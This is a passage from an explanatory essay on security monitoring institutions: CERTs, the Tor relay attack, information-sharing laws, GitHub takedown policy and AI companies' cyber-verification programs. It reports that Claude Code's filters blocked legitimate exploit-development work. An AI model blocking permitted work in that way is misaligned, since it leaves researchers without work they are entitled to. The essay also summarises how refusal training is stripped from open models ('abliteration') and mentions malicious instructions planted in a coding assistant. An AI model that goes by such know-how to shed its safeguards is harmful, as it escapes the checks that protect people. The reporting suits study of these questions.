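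The European Commission had proposed a looser law a few months after the reprimand, and it took effect in June 2022, before the year was up. It gave Europol 18 months to sort a dataset, with a possible extension to three years, and let it keep using the old datasets for investigations already under way. The supervisor protested that lawmakers had retroactively legalised the storage he had ordered Europol to end, and he asked the EU's General Court to annul those provisions. In 2023 the court dismissed the case because he had no standing to bring it, without deciding whether the provisions were lawful.

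## The record of computer emergency response teams

A computer emergency response team (CERT) coordinates the handling of security flaws and attacks. Unlike police forces, which can seize a phone and hand its contents to Europol, a CERT usually has no power to seize anything. It learns about flaws and attacks because companies, governments and researchers choose to report them.

The US Defense Department funded the first team, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, in 1988. The Morris worm, a self-copying program, had disabled a sizeable part of the early internet, and the people trying to stop it had no reliable way to reach one another. Several hundred teams now belong to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), founded in 1990.

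### Why rivals have to trust these teams

If a phone maker finds a flaw in chip software that a competitor also uses, it may not want to call the competitor. It can instead tell a CERT, which warns the other maker so that both can publish a fix on the same day. Until then, attackers could use the report to exploit the flaw. The report may also be evidence of carelessness that a regulator or a customer's lawyer would like to see.

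A small loss of trust can therefore stop a company from reporting. If a team's help is worth $50,000 to the company on average, and a report that reaches a thief, a rival or a prosecutor costs it $5 million, the company gains by reporting only if it thinks the chance of that happening is below 1%. A scandal that raises its estimate from 0.5% to 2% would end its reporting.

The best-known tool for reassuring senders is the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that senders attach to information. Red restricts the information to the people who receive it directly. Amber lets them share it with colleagues and clients who need to know, and a stricter version excludes clients. Green allows sharing within the security community, and clear sets no limit. Visner (2026) told a congressional subcommittee that the Space Information Sharing and Analysis Center uses the protocol to control who sees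 its reports. The center's members, mostly companies and universities, provide most of its funding, and it has agreements with US agencies and with authorities from Canada to Taiwan. A label can stay on a report across all those borders, while no one country's law could easily cover them all.

But the labels deal with only one of the four ways monitoring outgrows its purpose, the spread of data to new recipients. An agency that receives an amber report can keep it for decades, or use it to investigate the sender, without violating the label. A court order also overrides the label.

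FIRST's code of ethics calls for teams to keep confidences, respect human rights and collect only what they need, but it is guidance and relies on teams to follow it.

The teams' hardest promise to keep is that they will stay separate from police and intelligence agencies, because governments run many of the teams. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It has tried to reassure companies with a narrower promise, agreeing with the data protection regulator not to pass on what a company told it about an incident without first seeking the company's consent.

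In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that a state should not harm the systems of another state's authorised computer emergency response teams (CERTs), or use its own CERTs for malicious international activity. This norm is voluntary, and the experts didn't define "malicious". It doesn't cover domestic use, so a state could use its CERT to watch its own dissidents without breaching it. There is no well-known case of one government holding another to the norm.

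### The Tor case

On 30 January 2014, 115 new machines joined Tor, a volunteer-run network that hides who is visiting which website. Bentham's Gaze's *How Tor’s privacy was (momentarily) broken, and the questions it raises* explains that a user's traffic passes through three relays. The first has the user's address and the last has the destination, but none has both. About 3% of the traffic went to "hidden services", sites that exist only inside the network and whose operators are also anonymous. Some sold drugs, and others published journalism about the mafia.

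The attackers used the new relays to identify users as they looked up hidden services. To find a hidden service, Tor's software contacts a directory relay, which receives the service's name but not the user's address. A directory relay controlled by the attackers encoded the name in a pattern of message headers and sent it back toward the user. If the attackers also controlled the user's first relay, that relay decoded the pattern and matched the name to the user's address.

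According to the Tor Project, the attackers' machines came to provide about 6.4% of the capacity for first relays. At the time, Tor's software kept three first relays at once and replaced them every month or two. A user who went through nine in five months would have had up to a 45% chance (1 − 0.936⁹) of choosing at least one of the attackers'. The share of users exposed was lower, because the lookup also had to reach one of the attackers' directory relays, but the attack plainly wasn't aimed at a few suspects.

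Within weeks of the relays' arrival, researchers at the CERT Coordination Center proposed a talk to Black Hat, a large security conference, on a new way to identify Tor users. Princeton CITP's *Why were CERT researchers attacking Tor?* (2014) gives the sequence. The Tor Project heard of the research in the spring and asked for details, which the researchers declined to give. In early June, Black Hat posted a summary saying that the researchers had carried out the attack on the live network. In late June, the researchers gave Tor a few hints. Tor's developers found the relays on 4 July and removed them. Black Hat cancelled the talk on 21 July because the university had not approved the material for release, and Tor's developers released a fix on 30 July.

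Accounts differ on whether the researchers told Tor about the flaw. According to Bentham's Gaze, they gave no advance notice. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2015) wrote the same in *Did Carnegie Mellon Attack Tor for the FBI?*, but corrected himself a month later: "CERT did disclose to Tor." He didn't say when CERT did so or how much it disclosed. Most likely, Tor received the late hints and had to work out the rest. Software makers expect far more from a CERT, and the hints came after the relays had been running for almost five months.

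The data then reached the FBI. In January 2015 police arrested Brian Farrell, who had worked for Silk Road 2.0, a drug market that ran as a hidden service. According to court papers filed later that year, a "university-based research institute" had supplied the information that identified him. In February 2016 the judge confirmed that the institute was Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses the CERT Coordination Center. The Defense Department had paid for the research, and investigators had obtained Farrell's IP address with a subpoena.

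The Tor Project said in November 2015 that it had been told the FBI paid Carnegie Mellon at least $1 million. The FBI called the allegation inaccurate. The university replied without mentioning Tor, saying that it sometimes received subpoenas for information about its research, that it obeyed the law, and that it "receives no funding for its compliance". Nobody has produced evidence of an FBI payment. However, the university's denial covers only its compliance with subpoenas, not the research itself, which another part of the government was already funding.

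The addresses reached the police without anyone breaking a promise. The Tor users had never agreed to anything, and the university says it had no choice once the subpoena arrived. It could have avoided this only earlier, when the researchers collected live users' addresses and kept them. A test on their own accounts could have shown that the attack worked. The project did not stay separate from the police because nobody had designed it to avoid holding data that the university could be made to hand over.

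The Tor Project made most of the changes that followed. It changed its software so that each user has a single first relay and keeps it for longer, and a later design hides the names of hidden services from the directory relays. Its volunteer Research Safety Board now advises researchers before they experiment on the network, though consulting it is optional.

Many people evidently still trusted CERT after Schneier asked whether anyone did. In 2017 the discoverer of a serious flaw in Wi-Fi encryption used the CERT Coordination Center to warn manufacturers around the world. The discoverer had few other ways to reach so many companies at once, so the center's damaged reputation hurt it less than one might expect. An AI monitor would be similarly hard to punish if it became the only place to report dangerous behaviour.

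### The suspension of Huawei

FIRST admits teams from rival countries and companies, and most of its value comes from that breadth. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, on its Entity List. American organisations then needed a licence to give Huawei many kinds of technology, which can include unpublished technical information. FIRST is a US nonprofit, and in September 2019, after taking legal advice, it suspended Huawei's membership and said it regretted doing so.

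Export rules don't apply to published information, so Huawei could still read about a flaw after it was published. But it could no longer take part in the confidential exchange before publication, when a warning is most useful. Phone companies in dozens of countries run Huawei equipment, so slower warnings would also harm their customers.

In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, FIRST suspended its members from Russia and Belarus. This went further than the Huawei decision because it applied to teams by country, whether or not a government had listed them individually. FIRST had a reason that it lacked in 2019, which was that Ukrainian teams could hardly share reports of attacks with a group that might include their attackers. Russia's national center for computer incidents belongs to the FSB, the domestic security service.

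FIRST's neutrality failed when US law changed, even though its members hadn't turned against Huawei. Capping each funder's share, as Bollinger and colleagues propose, would not have helped, because the pressure came through the law of the country where FIRST is incorporated. An AI monitor that wants Chinese participants would have to consider this when choosing where to incorporate, or form separate legal bodies in several countries so that no single government could order all of them to exclude someone.

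### The US information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which President Obama signed in December 2015, replaces some of that trust with legal promises. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) describes the Act's core as a voluntary process through which companies and the federal government exchange "cyber threat indicators", meaning technical signs of an attack such as a malicious web address, and measures for defending against them. The Act protects companies that follow the rules from lawsuits over the sharing.

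Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any personal information that it knows at the time identifies a specific person and that isn't directly related to a threat. Federal agencies must also screen what they receive, and they may use it only for listed purposes. These include cybersecurity; preventing death, serious injury or serious economic harm; protecting children; and prosecuting certain crimes, such as identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets.

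These limits are stricter than anything the AI companies have published about their own sharing, but they have gaps. If a vendor shared the address of the doctoral student's demonstration as an indicator of an attack on AI assistants, it could leave her pseudonym in the address by arguing that the whole address relates to the threat. "Serious economic harm" is also a broad purpose in a country where officials describe delays to data centers as an economic threat. The Act also exempts shared indicators from freedom of information laws, which helped to expose the London police's drill music requests.

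Inspectors general from seven agencies must review the sharing every two years, and they have generally judged the privacy procedures adequate. Their clearest criticism has been that the system carried too little information. In 2024 the Homeland Security inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through the government's automated system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing. No agency is publicly known to have tried to use the indicators for a purpose outside the list of permitted uses, so the limits on use are untested. The Act seems to have had less effect on both surveillance and cyber defence than some people expected.

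Like the power to search foreign intelligence, the Act has an expiry date, and the date has now arrived several times:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress extended it to 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | A spending law extended it to 30 September 2026, with effect back to the original lapse |
| Autumn 2026 | A stopgap measure extended it to 11 December 2026 |

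During the first lapse, Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* said the expiry had "quietly reshaped" how companies should approach sharing. After the November extension, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), also a law firm, warned clients to prepare for another lapse. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, a briefing on the February law, describes how Congress closed the gap retroactively.

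When Section 702 expires, the government loses a foreign intelligence power. The 2015 Act both encourages companies to share information and protects the people whose data is shared, so its expiry ended both. Companies could still share information under other laws, at greater legal risk, but for six weeks the Act did not require them to remove names. The limits still applied to information that agencies had received before the lapse. If Congress wants an expiry date to protect privacy, it should let the power expire but keep the restrictions in force.

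Renewal of the Act has stalled in the Senate over a dispute about speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported in October that Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible Senate committee, would accept a long-term renewal only with a provision on speech. Paul has long accused the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs the automated system and shares the Act's initials, of helping to suppress lawful posts. CISA was among the agencies in the lawsuit over contacts with social media platforms. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the Act through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill.

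Paul's demand shows that a monitor can lose support for its work in one field because of its reputation in another. Nobody has shown that the indicator system was used against political speech, but the agency that ran it also talked to platforms about election rumours.

### Compulsory reporting in China and the European Union

Some governments now require reporting instead of relying on trust. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report any flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. Under the same rules, researchers generally may not publish a flaw before a fix exists, and they may not give an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker.

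A few months later, in November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a free software component used in a vast number of programs, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. Security researchers almost everywhere would consider that the right thing to do. In December the Chinese ministry suspended its cooperation with Alibaba Cloud on cyber threats for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. The penalty was mild, but it gave Chinese companies a reason to report flaws to the government quickly.

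Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reported in 2023 that flaws submitted under the rules reach the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. An intelligence agency can use an unfixed flaw to break into systems, including those of dissidents abroad. Microsoft had already suggested that the rules might help explain a rise in Chinese state hackers' use of unknown flaws, though this evidence is circumstantial.

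A reporting duty under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers have to report only flaws that attackers are already using and severe incidents affecting their products' security. They must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| | US Act of 2015 | Chinese rules | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
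|---|---|---|---|
| What the report concerns | Signs of attacks and defences against them | Any flaw in the maker's product | Flaws that attackers are using, and severe incidents |
| Deadline | None, because sharing is voluntary | 48 hours | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller report |
| Who receives it | Other companies or the government | The industry ministry | A national response team and ENISA |
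| Effect on researchers | The Act doesn't restrict publication | They generally have to wait for a fix | The duty falls on manufacturers |

In a 2023 open letter, dozens of security specialists objected to an early version of the EU rule. They feared that governments would use the reports for intelligence or surveillance, and that a collection of unfixed flaws would attract thieves. The second risk grows with the number of recipients. The national team that first receives a report normally passes it to the teams in other countries where the product is on sale, so up to 28 bodies (27 national teams and ENISA) may receive a report on popular software. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a given report, the chance of at least one leak in a year with 100 such reports would be 94%.

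The final law lets the first team to receive a report delay passing it on when it has good security grounds. This reduces the danger from leaks, but it leaves the decision to a team that may have close ties to its own country's intelligence service. After less than three months, there is no public evidence of how teams are using the power.

The three systems would treat the doctoral student differently. In the United States she could publish her demonstration, subject to the code host's rules on exploit code. She could also publish it in the EU, and if thieves then used the flaw, the assistant's maker would probably have to report it. In China she could tell the maker, but posting on her forum would be risky because foreigners could read the details before a fix existed. A reporting duty as wide as China's can thus make the ordinary exchange of research findings an offence.

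### The proposal to make AI critical infrastructure

In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, asked the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. The US government recognises 16, including energy, water and hospitals. US law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), from the think tank American Security Project, had called in June for AI data centers to become the 17th sector.

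Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* gives three main reasons. AI faces unusual attacks, such as poisoned training data, stolen model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and distillation. A few companies build the models that everybody else depends on, so one compromised model could spread a weakness widely. And AI systems depend on power grids and fiber cables that enemies can cut, while hospitals, banks and the armed forces increasingly depend on AI.

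The report supports these claims with two incidents. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into an official Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error stopped them from running. In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon's data centers, which showed that physical strikes are also a danger. A company that detected such an attack could help its rivals by warning them, so there is a strong case for something like a CERT for AI.

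Under the proposal, a lead agency would coordinate security across the sector and help write standards. AI companies would have to report serious cyber incidents under a 2022 law. The intelligence agencies would assess risks to the sector and share their assessments with industry "as permitted by law and regulation". Jessica Maksimov, a co-author, said in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that CISA should be the lead agency because it already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that cross industries.

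Unnamed sources told Boguslaw that the designation would serve mainly to "step up surveillance activities on individual critics" of AI models. In another article, he argues that the designation would give Anthropic, OpenAI and Google more access to federal intelligence and embolden them to influence what agencies regard as a threat.

The published proposal doesn't support the claim about its main purpose, since it is about sabotage, theft and power cuts and doesn't mention protesters. It also calls for enforceable security standards and an audit of data centers, which the companies might well prefer to avoid. Police also don't need a designation to watch AI's critics, as the Philadelphia bulletin showed.

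The claim about its likely effects is more persuasive. Pennsylvania's bulletins on gas drilling opponents also came from a programme to protect infrastructure. That programme could lead to surveillance of critics without anyone intending it at the start, because officials had a duty to warn infrastructure owners about threats and no rule excluded lawful opposition.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's definition of the sector would make this easier to repeat. It includes AI companies, chip factories, data centers, and the power lines and cables built to serve them, so a farmer who opposes a power line across his land could be treated as an opponent of critical infrastructure. More than a dozen states have raised the penalties for trespass or damage at critical infrastructure sites since 2017. These states write their own lists of what counts, so a federal designation wouldn't change their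 laws automatically, but it would give legislators a reason to add data centers.

The protections in the 2015 Act would do little for the farmer because they apply to cyber threat indicators, and a list of people expected at a planning meeting isn't one. The Act wouldn't require an agency to remove names before sending that list to a data center's owner, and its limits on use wouldn't apply to the list. The proposal adds no limit beyond its reference to existing law.

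CISA is also in poor shape to lead. It has lost about a third of its staff under Trump and cut back its help to infrastructure operators (McKay 2026, *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*). Trump's nominee to run it, Michael LoSapio, is the chief information security officer of Palantir. That doesn't disqualify him, since he has presumably spent his career defending networks, but Palantir's involvement alone frightened aid workers in Syria, and an agency he led might frighten some critics of AI too.

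Former officials doubt that the designation will come quickly. Matt Hayden, who worked on infrastructure security at Homeland Security, predicted that departments would fight over jurisdiction. He also pointed to ANCHOR-CI, a programme the department introduced in July that lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. OpenAI or Anthropic could gain many of the benefits that way, without a presidential memorandum and the public argument that would come with it. Congress or the president could attach conditions to a new sector, but adding one company at a time may attract too little attention for anyone to ask for conditions.

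CyberScoop reported that a CISA official was already discussing plans for an AI information-sharing center in February. If it resembles the space industry's center, it will draw on open sources as well as its members' data, and so could collect posts like the student's. Its founders could limit it to technical attacks and to violence or sabotage against people and sites. They could also bar it from circulating information about lawful protest, apply the 2015 Act's rule on removing names to every report, and publish how many reports named a person. Companies deciding whether to join would have some reason to want these rules too, since a center known for watching protesters could lose the support it needs, as CISA has found with Rand Paul.

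## Takedown logs and the treatment of security research

An AI information-sharing center could circulate the address of the doctoral student's demonstration, but only the site hosting the code could take it down. For most open-source programmers that site is GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary with more than 150 million developers and 518 million projects. GitHub publishes many of the takedown demands it receives, so outsiders can often see what happened after a complaint about a program, which they can rarely do when an AI company bans an account.

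### What GitHub publishes about removals

A government that wants GitHub to remove illegal content must send the request from an official agency, identify the content, and cite the law or court order that makes it illegal. GitHub then notifies the affected users, lets them appeal, limits the block to that country when possible, and posts the request in a public repository. GitHub says it posts the requests "to document their potential to chill speech".

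In October 2019, the Guardia Civil, a Spanish national police force, asked GitHub to remove an app that Catalan protesters used to organise demonstrations. It described the movement behind the app as a criminal organisation that drove people to commit terrorist attacks. GitHub restricted the app and published the request. The log was partly effective because anyone could read how the police had described a protest movement, but the protesters still lost access to the download.

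Governments can also report that a project breaks GitHub's own terms of service. GitHub handles such a report like anyone else's, but it tells the user that a government sent it and allows an appeal. In 2025 GitHub clarified that its public repository contains only the requests that led to a removal under local law. Requests that GitHub refused, or granted under its own terms, appear only as numbers in its transparency reports. This is a serious gap, because if a police force got a program removed under GitHub's terms, as the London police did with drill music under Meta's rules, the programmer would find out but the public would see no document.

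Government requests were rare in the log's early years. GitHub's *2016 Transparency Report* counted five from Russia and one from China. Copyright complaints are far more common. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law, a host avoids liability for what its users copy if it removes material after a valid complaint. GitHub publishes the valid notices and also receives thousands that are automated, incomplete or inaccurate. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* gives the totals for 2025, and its *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year* gives those for 2024.

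| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown notices processed | 2,000 | 2,661 | +33% |
| Repositories removed | 31,151 | 47,228 | +52% |
| Claims that a program bypasses copy protection | about 460 | 645 | +41% |

GitHub removed roughly one repository in 11,000 in 2025, an average of 18 for each notice. August and November skewed that average, with 23,387 removals, nearly half the year's total. TorrentFreak infers that a few bulk complaints hit projects with many forks, copies that other programmers make to modify or preserve a project. One complaint against a popular project can remove thousands of forks without anyone having to look at each one.

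Anthropic made a conspicuous mistake of this kind in 2026. On 31 March it accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent, and people copied the code to GitHub. Anthropic sent a copyright notice, and GitHub disabled a network of about 8,100 repositories, many of them forks of a different repository that Anthropic had made public. After programmers complained, Anthropic said it had not meant the notice to reach so many repositories, and reduced it to one repository and 96 forks. The evidence was unusually easy to check because GitHub had published the notice and the size of the network.

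### youtube-dl and the million-dollar fund

In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record labels, demanded that GitHub remove youtube-dl, a free program for downloading online videos, and GitHub complied. The program contained none of the labels' music. The RIAA relied on Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing a digital lock on a copyrighted work or supplying tools for doing so.

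The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote to GitHub on behalf of the program's maintainers. EFF explained that some YouTube pages include a short script that calculates a number, which the viewer's software sends back to get the video. Youtube-dl runs the script just as any web browser does, so it uses the mechanism as YouTube intended and bypasses no protection. The RIAA had also objected to links to commercial music videos in the program's test files. EFF thought the links were lawful, but the maintainers replaced them anyway.

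GitHub restored the program in November with all its functions. Journalists and activists had argued that they needed it to save eyewitness videos before someone deleted them. WITNESS's *Archivists' Victory over Overbroad Copyright Claim* quotes GitHub's view that Section 1201, applied to source code, is "outdated and too broad". GitHub promised that technical experts would review future claims of this type and that owners could dispute them before a removal. If the reviewers can't tell whether a claim is valid, the code stays up.

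This review has held up. Similar complaints have since taken youtube-dl's own website offline, according to TorrentFreak, but the code is still on GitHub. Circumvention claims rose from 63 in 2020 to 645 in 2025, partly because GitHub added questions about circumvention to its complaint form in 2022. Reviewing them is expensive for GitHub, and a smaller host probably couldn't afford it.

GitHub also set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against unwarranted Section 1201 claims. The fund is untested, since no well-known case has depended on it. Stanford spent millions defending its election researchers, which suggests the fund would cover only part of one serious lawsuit. youtube-dl's maintainers won with EFF's lawyers before the fund existed. A programmer who is less likely to attract public sympathy would benefit more from a host that refuses to remove the code in the first place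 than from the fund.

In March 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Cox v. Sony* that an internet provider is not liable for its customers' piracy merely because it knows about it. The ruling, which GitHub welcomed in its *Developer policy update*, reduces the legal risk of rejecting a doubtful takedown complaint.

### The Exchange exploit and the rule on dual-use code

In March 2021 several hacking groups, one of them working for the Chinese government, were using four newly disclosed flaws to break into Microsoft Exchange email servers, and had already entered at least 30,000 in the United States. Nguyen Jang, an independent security researcher, posted code on GitHub that combined two of the flaws, and GitHub removed it within hours. A GitHub spokesperson told Vice that attackers were actively exploiting the flaw the code demonstrated.

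Jang told Vice that the removal was "ok". He had wanted to warn people to update their servers, and he said the code needed changes before it would run. Three other researchers confirmed that it worked once adjusted. Many security researchers were angrier than Jang, because GitHub, which Microsoft owned, had removed an exploit for a Microsoft product while still hosting exploits for other companies' products. Nobody has shown that Microsoft ordered the removal.

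Seven weeks later, GitHub proposed new rules in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021) and gave the public until 1 June to comment. SecurityWeek reported that the security community was unhappy with the draft. GitHub conceded in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) that readers could take the earlier wording as hostile to dual-use projects, and the final version explicitly permits such projects.

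GitHub now forbids people to use the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, which it defines as overconsumption of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss. It assumes that people who post research code mean well. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict access to a specific copy of a dual-use program to disrupt an attack that is using the site to distribute it. It usually does this by requiring visitors to log in, and removes the content entirely only as a last resort. Owners can appeal.

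Under this rule, GitHub would have struggled to justify removing Jang's code. Attackers were exploiting the flaws, but they had their own tools, and nothing in GitHub's explanation suggested that they were getting his code from the site. However, he had posted it as a gist, a quick way to share a single file, and GitHub can't put a gist behind a login. If attackers had begun using it, GitHub's only option would have been the last resort of taking it down.

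The rule covers the student's demonstration well. GitHub recommends that she describe the danger in the project's README and give a contact address, so that anyone with a complaint can write to her first. She shouldn't upload the code to npm, a registry from which programs install components automatically, because GitHub doesn't regard npm as a place for research. There is no well-known case since 2021 of Microsoft or a government pressing GitHub to remove an exploit that the rule protects, so the rule is untested.

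### Tornado Cash

GitHub's policies are written for cases where somebody asks it to remove something. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency "mixer" that pools many people's deposits so that observers can't match the money going in with the money coming out. People use mixers for ordinary privacy, but the Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through this one, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The sanctions barred Americans from dealing with the service.

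GitHub took down the code and suspended two contributors' accounts. Dutch police arrested one of the developers within days. Matthew Green, a cryptography professor who used the code in his classes, lost access to it. EFF (2023), which represented Green, wrote that the order caused "a tremendous chilling effect" among programmers, partly because the Treasury had not distinguished the service from the software. GitHub's safeguards for government requests did not apply, because the Treasury could frighten GitHub into removing the code without filing a request.

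After five weeks, the Treasury changed course and issued guidance that Americans could copy, publish, discuss and teach the code "absent additional facts". GitHub then restored the repositories in read-only mode, so people could view the code but not develop it there, as The Block's *GitHub restores Tornado Cash's code in 'read-only' mode* reported. EFF pointed out that the guidance didn't cover reusing the code in another project, and that nobody could tell what the "additional facts" might be.

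The courts took much longer. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for six users who had challenged the sanctions on Tornado Cash. *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, by Levin, McDonald and colleagues, explains the reasoning. The law let the Treasury block "property". The court held that the programs Tornado Cash ran on weren't property, because nobody could alter or remove them once they were on the blockchain, and so nobody could own them or keep others from using them. The court did not decide whether sanctions on software violate the freedom to publish it. Programs that someone still controls may still be subject to sanctions. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025.

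Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, still faces a second trial. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on money laundering or sanctions charges. The U.S. Attorney's Office in Manhattan said he knowingly ran a business that moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds. Storm says the government is prosecuting him for software he helped write. The difference between running such a business and writing software matters to open-source programmers, and the first verdict leaves it unclear for people who both write a tool and profit from its use. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that his request for an acquittal was still undecided in August.

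Something similar could happen to an open AI model. If the Treasury imposed sanctions on a laboratory that publishes its models, every American host would have to guess whether keeping a copy online counted as dealing with the laboratory, and a cautious lawyer would advise deleting it.

### Models without refusals, deepfake tools and AI-written exploits

Hugging Face, the largest host of open AI models, faces a version of the dual-use question that GitHub did not face in 2021. Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that anyone with a copy of a model can largely remove this training. They compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, found a direction that separated the two, and edited the model so it could no longer represent that direction. The edited model stopped refusing but otherwise worked much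 as before.

People have uploaded thousands of models altered in this way, often under the label "abliterated", and Hugging Face has no general rule against them. Safety researchers use them to study how refusal works and to measure what a model could do for a criminal. A ban would hinder that work, and copies would survive elsewhere. Criminals benefit from these models too, but the forum posts that the Cambridge researchers studied suggest that chatbots without safety rules have so far disappointed most of their buyers.

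Hugging Face's decision about a model can depend on how its maker uses it. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a YouTube presenter, trained a model on posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, and had it post thousands of messages there without saying that a machine had written them. Hugging Face first restricted downloads of the model and then disabled them, citing the risk of misuse. Researchers disagreed about whether the model had any scientific value, but there was little doubt about how Kilcher had used it.

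The evidence is also fairly clear for many deepfake tools, because their names and descriptions reveal their purpose. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people after payment companies pressed it to tighten its rules. The news site 404 Media found that users then moved more than 5,000 of these models, mostly of famous women, to Hugging Face. A model trained to produce one woman's face and body without her consent has no obvious research use, and a host can remove it without restricting image generation in general.

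GitHub judges software by its purpose. Since 2024 it has banned projects designed or promoted for making sexual images of someone without consent, but it allows general face-swapping programs. In 2025 it proposed moving this rule into a separate policy on synthetic media and AI tools, and again invited public comment for 30 days. The rule spares film-makers and deepfake researchers, but an abuser can get around it by deleting a few words from a project's description. WIRED reported in January 2025 that GitHub had missed more than a dozen programs used to make such images.

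GitHub's rule on exploits is the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the code, which seems right because a defender can learn as much from a model's working demonstration as from Jang's. AI also weakens the case for removal. If an attacker can ask a model to write an exploit from the published fix, taking down one copy delays him less than it would have in 2021, while researchers lose just as much.

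Hugging Face, like GitHub, publishes legal takedown notices. Such a log can't cover models that staff remove under the company's content rules, because no outside party has sent a legal notice. Those removals are the ones most likely to involve a judgment about research. If Hugging Face published a short entry for each, giving the rule and the type of evidence, outsiders could check whether it treats altered models and their makers consistently.

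### Security researchers and the AI companies' filters

GitHub assumes good intentions, whereas AI companies often design their automated filters on the opposite assumption. Anthropic blocks cybersecurity requests to Claude for work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware. By default, it also blocks "high-risk dual use" requests, such as exploiting a flaw or building attack tools, even though defenders do this work every day. One reason for the difference is that GitHub hosts exploits that somebody has already written, while Claude can write new ones for whoever asks.

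In early April 2026, security researchers complained that Claude Code had begun to block work it had allowed a few days earlier. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Tim Becker tried to resume several exploit development sessions and got the same error each time. Long sessions are especially likely to run into false blocks. If a filter wrongly stops 1% of legitimate requests and a researcher makes 200 such requests in a day, the chance of at least one false block is 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

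Later that month Anthropic launched its Cyber Verification Program, which lets defenders apply to have the second type of block relaxed. OpenAI has a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Both schemes treat individuals less generously than organisations.

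| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What an individual must provide | Identity verification, a description of the work and a promise to follow security controls | Government ID, know-your-customer checks, a paid plan and a hardware security key |
| What organisations can get | All tiers, on enterprise and developer plans | Access through a separate process |
| What individuals can get | The "Defense" tier only | Trusted access, if they pass the checks |
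| What to do about a wrong block or refusal | Approved users can send a form to the safeguards team | Contact customer support |

The checks work smoothly for some people but not for others. AppSec Santa (2026) published an account by a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a researcher at a large company reported passing the identity check, but OpenAI still refused access. Support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. Anthropic had approved the same person at once. Users in another thread, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, described previously verified researchers who could not get back in. These few complaints come from people who had problems, so they don't show how often the checks go wrong.

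Anthropic warns approved users that its filters may still block permitted work. In September it told a customer that staff would review any specific block an approved user reported, according to a copy of the email on Fintable (2026). This gives approved users a way to appeal, but the team that runs the filter decides the appeals, and the email offers the appeal form only to people already in the program. OpenAI's threads suggest that people it wrongly refuses access have nobody to appeal to.

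Independent researchers are the first group at a disadvantage. Anthropic says that individual applicants can get only the lowest tier "at this time", so a skilled freelancer may have less access than a junior employee of a security firm. OpenAI's hardware key is cheap by American standards, but the key plus a paid plan may cost a student in a poor country a month's spending money. The deadline for getting a key was also confusing, because Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave it as 1 September, while OpenAI's help page gave existing users until 1 October. Those who miss it keep ordinary access to ChatGPT.

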